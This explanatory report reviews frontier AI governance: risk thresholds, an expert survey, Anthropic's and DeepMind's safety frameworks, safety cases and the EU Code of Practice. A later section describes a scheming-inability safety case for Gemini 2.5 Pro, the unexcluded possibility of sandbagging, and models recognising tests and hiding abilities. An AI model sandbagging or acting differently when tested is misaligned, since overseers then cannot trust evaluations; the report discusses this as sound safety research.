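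Someone has to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, copied the limits used elsewhere, or, more rarely, weighed costs against benefits. The authors think AI may need the last method because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death by looking at aviation, using company revenue to measure its benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

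Greater benefits or costlier safeguards are reasons for a looser limit. Uncertainty can be a reason for either a stricter or a looser limit, because a stricter one blocks more harmless models but lets through fewer dangerous ones. The authors favour a wider margin of safety where the harm would be larger and harder to reverse.

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm to the public, whereas a compute or capability threshold can flag a harmless model. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unknowingly tolerate far more risk in one area than in the other. Koessler and her coauthors concede that risk estimates would allow this comparison even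 without thresholds.

There are two further arguments for a company having a limit as well as estimates. A limit obliges the company to act on what it finds, and setting it in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

But a company that cannot change the limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate, and a calculation can make a convenient answer look rigorous. The authors reply that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also split a risk into stages and give each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one would judge only how much the model helps with acquiring the material, and another only how much it helps with release. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but the result can still be wrong. If five assessors each overestimate their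 stage by a factor of two, the combined estimate is 32 times too high.

The authors' fifth argument is that a limit on risk lets a regulator leave the choice of safeguards to the company, which can then look for cheaper and better ones as the technology changes. But the regulator then has to check every estimate, which takes a lot of effort and expertise. Companies could help by explaining their reasoning in safety cases, but officials might still need to make their own estimates.

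Some critics object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose supplier cannot foresee its uses or be held responsible for them. The authors reply that criminal law and the law of damages face the same problem and do not hold people responsible for everything they cause. A regulator could limit risk thresholds to cases where a single event could do great harm and no other company further along the chain can be held accountable. One example is a gang using an AI company's own chatbot to attack a power grid.

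Others doubt that a society could agree on the value of a life, or on how much to care about future generations. The authors answer that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. This is a good reason to discuss the choices openly, though people could do that without settling on a number.

The authors think the strongest objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and weak points, so neither has all the information. The authors propose developing better methods and collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm.

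Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the difficulty is more basic, because analysts can't give a probability to an event that nobody has imagined. They start from a simple insurance model in which the total loss up to time t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the model, an analyst must know how large the losses from a catastrophe could be, and therefore what could go wrong.

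Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. As a precedent, the US terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The insurers had the place, time and wind direction, so they could work out which of their customers it would affect. But they only had to estimate the size of the loss. A risk threshold also requires an estimate of likelihood, which is harder to make for an attack without precedent. Carpenter and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for their procedure but have not yet tried it on an AI risk.

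### What experts think of risk thresholds

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A company that exceeds a risk threshold should examine the system further before deployment | 1.49 |
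| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There is a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Between the two limits, the ALARP principle should apply | 0.90 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

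These answers support the view that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, although a mean of zero may reflect a split between people who want a strict rule and people who reject one. The experts were less keen on using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, the use that Koessler and colleagues had put first. A related statement, that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaged 0.70 among experts outside the private sector and −0.08 among those within it, whose companies would have to do the work.

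Koessler and colleagues preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. Another result weakens their case. The respondents worried about the limits of such tests (1.21) almost exactly as much as about the lack of methods for estimating risk.

The paper calls regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and regulators have better incentives to protect them. The experts firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). A regulator could meet much of the concern about governments deciding alone by consulting widely before it sets a limit.

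The survey is not an independent check on the paper. Schuett co-wrote both, the survey's definition of a risk threshold comes from the paper, and none of its questions directly addressed whether thresholds are a good idea.

People from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI companies and officials for a discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's account of it, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports the familiar objection that AI is too new and too general for the kind of limits those industries use. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. Several pointed out that it is hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, a step the paper's main recommendation depends on.

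### What companies and the EU do

Few companies define how much risk they accept, and even fewer quantify it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five companies on whether they had expressed their risk tolerance fully in numbers, as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI scored 50%, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta scored zero. The industry's view, given in the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, is that risk thresholds are the most direct approach but hard to put into practice, so capability thresholds are an effective compromise.

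The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar structure. Anderljung helped to draft it as a vice-chair. The Code requires a company to define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on capabilities and, if it wishes, also on risk estimates. The company must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

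The Code is therefore stricter than the paper in one respect, since a finding that the risk is unacceptable stops the release. But it sets no limit itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the level of risk they consider acceptable, though they have to fix it in advance. The Code requires an estimate of probability and severity, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". In the grid example, the company could set a tier at level B and call the risk moderate. It would have to justify that judgement to the EU's AI Office, but it would not have to say whether it accepts 0.1 points or 1 point.

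Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped that promise. The company argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that the world could become less safe if it paused while careless competitors went ahead. It now commits unconditionally to a smaller set of safeguards and presents the stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It will delay development on safety grounds in certain cases, for example if it has a clear lead in building a model that could greatly speed up AI research.

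In place of the old promise, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. This resembles the 2024 paper's idea of involving the board when risk is high, except that here the board's involvement depends on the kind of argument the company uses rather than the size of the risk.

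In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who co-wrote the 2024 paper under the name Schuett, at first disliked the change but came round to it. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the old policy already contained an escape clause in case competitors had weaker safeguards. They prefer an honest account of these constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. One of Anthropic's reasons for the change, they report, was that the old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. So the temptation to report a convenient result, which Koessler and colleagues had counted against risk thresholds, also affects capability thresholds.

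Capability thresholds are also becoming harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out that it had required more subjective judgement than it would like. Later versions of the policy give the trust more power, including the right to request an outside review of a risk report. In April the company also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

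## Showing that a system is safe enough and deciding who sets the requirements

A limit on risk does little good unless someone can show that a particular system stays within it. Developers in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024), Koessler and four colleagues at GovAI recommended that companies write safety cases for their next generation of models and release later generations only after a safety case has passed internal review.

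A safety case has four parts. The scope describes the system and the setting in which the argument holds. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The evidence can be anything from test results to expert judgement. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

The developer first writes the case, ideally starting when it plans the training run. A reviewer inside or outside the company then checks whether the smaller claims together show that the objective is met and whether the evidence supports each claim, and may repeat some of the tests. Finally, a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses the case and the review to decide whether to go ahead.

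### A worked example

The sketched safety case is for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year, which is within the range regulators of other industries accept for accidents of that size.

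The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. It depends on a set of red lines, which are abilities the model must not have. The evidence in the sketch has to support four claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| The developer has found the ways in which the model could cause 1,000 deaths | A report on how it identified risks, with outside verification |
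| A model that crosses no red line keeps the risk below 10⁻⁷ a year | Consultation with named experts on where to draw the lines |
| This model crosses no red line | Test results with the code used to produce them, and a report by outside testers |
| It will not cross one while the case is in force | A forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities |

Meeting such a low limit requires very reliable tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and that a model with this ability would have a one in a thousand chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ a year, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure that the tests had missed nothing, far more confidence than today's tests can support. The authors stress that the sketch only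 illustrates the format. They expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold.

The developer must also specify when the case expires. In the sketch, it allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, or 10²⁵ operations. Once improvements exceed this allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Some models now receive far more training than this. By Cursor's own figures, its further training of Composer 2.5 would use more than fifty times such an allowance.

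A company could do all this and still show only that it had followed its own safety framework. Buhl and colleagues want it to justify the framework as well. In the power grid example, a company reporting compliance would only have to show that a new model is below level B, where its framework requires extra safeguards. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why a model at level A, which can explain published attacks, is safe enough without those safeguards. If the company set level B too high, it could comply with its framework and still release a dangerous model.

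### The danger of false assurance

In 2004–05 the British military outsourced the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft. One of the aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed obvious risks. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which contractors produced large amounts of paperwork to support the claim that the aircraft was safe when it was not.

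Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the safety case method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines how regulators use safety cases, and she summarised her objections in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same bias. She also considered it impractical to expect regulators to have the expertise to judge any argument a company might make. She preferred rules based on past experience because, as she wrote in the thread, a company that has to follow a set process can't choose the evidence.

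In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that the remedy for bias is a strong regulator that challenges every case. He had helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case rules after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, so he was partly defending his own work. He also found no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. He agreed with her that few rigorous studies existed, but pointed to a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case.

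Buhl and colleagues give a similar reply. They want different people to write, review and stress-test each case, and suggest that a third party could write an opposing "risk case". They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust and the reviewers more capable. They admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little such evidence for most other safety activities either. They reject the criticism that developers only ever write a safety case at the end of development, but they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible. Leveson's alternative is also harder to apply to frontier AI, because there have been few accidents from which to derive rules.

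A newer criticism comes from supporters of safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers build the case throughout a system's life and can change the design when they find a hazard early. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made during development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. Most safety cases for frontier AI instead start from a finished model and argue that testers found nothing dangerous. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects this with Leveson's worry, since a developer that has already built a system is under more pressure to show that it is safe.

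Feakins and colleagues also found a basic gap in a published template, which Buhl and Schuett helped write, for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template had no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues add that the British Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases.

Their complaint about timing applies less to the 2024 paper than to later work. Buhl and colleagues told developers to sketch the safety case while planning a training run and to update it after release. But their worked example contains no evidence about how the developer chose training data or methods to reduce the risk, so it does not show how a safety case could improve a model's design.

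### Safety cases in practice

Google DeepMind (2025) has come closest to adopting the proposal. When a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, the company develops a safety case alongside the safeguards. A corporate governance body reviews the case and must approve before general release. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

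Anthropic's risk reports contain much of what a safety case would, but each covers the company's systems together and does not argue that any one system is safe enough. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own circumstances (situational awareness) to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of this standard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of a safety case for frontier AI, in which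 six people reviewed DeepMind's case for about a day a week over three months.

The reviewers praised the clear argument and the decision to publish it, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case when deciding to release the model. The case did not define severe harm or specify which staff would use the model and under what oversight. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

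The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is good, although it was an accident and the safety case was about deliberate harm. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or 100 deaths.

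The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a release decision, though it may have been only a research exercise, and they saw none of the company's internal documents. Still, outsiders working part-time found important gaps in a case written by a leading AI company. This supports both Leveson's concern about bias and Wilkinson's view that a determined reviewer can counter it.

Inability arguments will get harder to make. Buhl and colleagues expected models to eventually cross the red lines, after which developers would have to argue that safeguards prevent a model from causing harm, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024, there were no well-established methods for making any of these arguments.

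The tests may stop being good evidence before that point. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. A low score means little if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do. Barrett and colleagues add that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so developers are building one of the abilities that the Gemini case relied on the model not having.

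### Broad principles or specific rules

If a government requires safety cases, someone must decide what they have to show. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which Koessler co-wrote with four others, discusses how specific the requirements for frontier AI should be and who should write them. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a company to test for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. Rules make it easier for companies and regulators to check compliance, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology but give companies less certainty and regulators more work.

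The choice between rules and principles can change over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific rules, which failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island yet still seemed too burdensome. From the 1990s they moved towards principles. Koessler and her co-authors expect AI regulation to move from principles to rules as people learn which practices work.

They propose asking two sets of questions about each requirement. The first set helps decide how specific it can be, and covers how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. The second helps decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail, and covers who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly, whose incentives fit its purpose and who can oversee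 the others. Standards bodies, for instance, may know the technology well, but they can be slow to reach consensus and industry may dominate them.

The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices, including adopting a safety framework. It concludes that the requirement to adopt one should stay broad for now. In 2024 the risks were poorly understood, capability thresholds were new, and experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate. Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise and confidential information to write a detailed requirement. Companies should therefore write their own frameworks under close oversight, and a law could be at least as specific as the promises they had made in Seoul. Lawmakers have done something like this, and Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York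 and the EU.

Reporting duties can be more specific from the start because regulators already know roughly what information they need, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with broad principles for most requirements. They say regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how companies apply these principles, perhaps with some officials working permanently in the companies' offices. They also recommend that governments urgently build up their regulators' expertise.

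Safety cases connect the first two recommendations. A principle such as "reduce risk to an acceptable level" can serve as the objective of a safety case. The company explains why its system meets the objective, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation. The regulator cannot use a list of required steps instead, because the principle doesn't specify what the company should do. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms need a regulator's approval of their safety case before they can get a licence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also turn the best practices they find in safety cases into rules for less advanced models. But they warn that regulators who rely on judgement may be inconsistent, and that companies may find it easier to win undue favours from them.

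### The EU's three levels

The EU has since combined principles and rules in a similar way. The AI Act sets the broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, describes in more detail how to do this. Companies can rely on the Code until there are European technical standards. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but then they must show that they comply in another way.

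The Code fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues fairly well. It lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable but sets specific reporting duties. A company must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The model report must include what is in substance a safety case, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and a description of the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and ten days if someone has died.

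The main difference is that the company itself decides whether to release the model. It normally has to submit its model report by the time it puts the model on the European market, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval. The Office examines the company's reasoning afterwards. This avoids delays while officials are still learning, but a flawed argument may go unnoticed until people are already using the model.

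Technical standards are the least developed of the three levels. The risk management standards that European standards bodies were drafting in 2024 were designed for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than for frontier models.

### Which assumptions still hold

Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind their recommendations and said a more rule-based approach might be better if some of those assumptions were wrong.

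| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true: nobody can list in advance how a general-purpose model might cause harm |
| Many safety practices are new | Still true: companies score poorly on risk analysis and evaluation |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly true, though outsiders found gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case |
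| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Better supported than in 2024 |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Less true of information in the EU, where companies now have to report; still a concern for expertise |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Plausible but largely untested |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of the largest companies, less clear for smaller ones that build on free models |

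Anthropic's decision to drop its promise on acceptable risk is good evidence of how incentives affect safety commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. On either account, a company that takes safety seriously changed its commitments partly because of what its competitors were doing. This strengthens the case for oversight, but it doesn't settle whether to use principles or rules. As Schuett and colleagues point out, a company with the wrong incentives may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule.

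The approach depends most on the assumption that regulators who cannot write good rules can still recognise a bad argument. Leveson's objection about expertise directly challenges this assumption. The Gemini review partly supports both sides. The reviewers found serious flaws, but they could not work out how much risk remained without a description of the whole system or the company's risk analysis. A regulator that can demand those documents should do better.

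The AI Office would also have far more to review. The Gemini review took about four person-months and covered only one kind of risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Reviewing each of them for one kind of risk at the same pace would take 55 person-years. The office could concentrate on the few most capable models, but outsiders would still have little way to judge the quality of its reviews, because it receives the full model reports in confidence.
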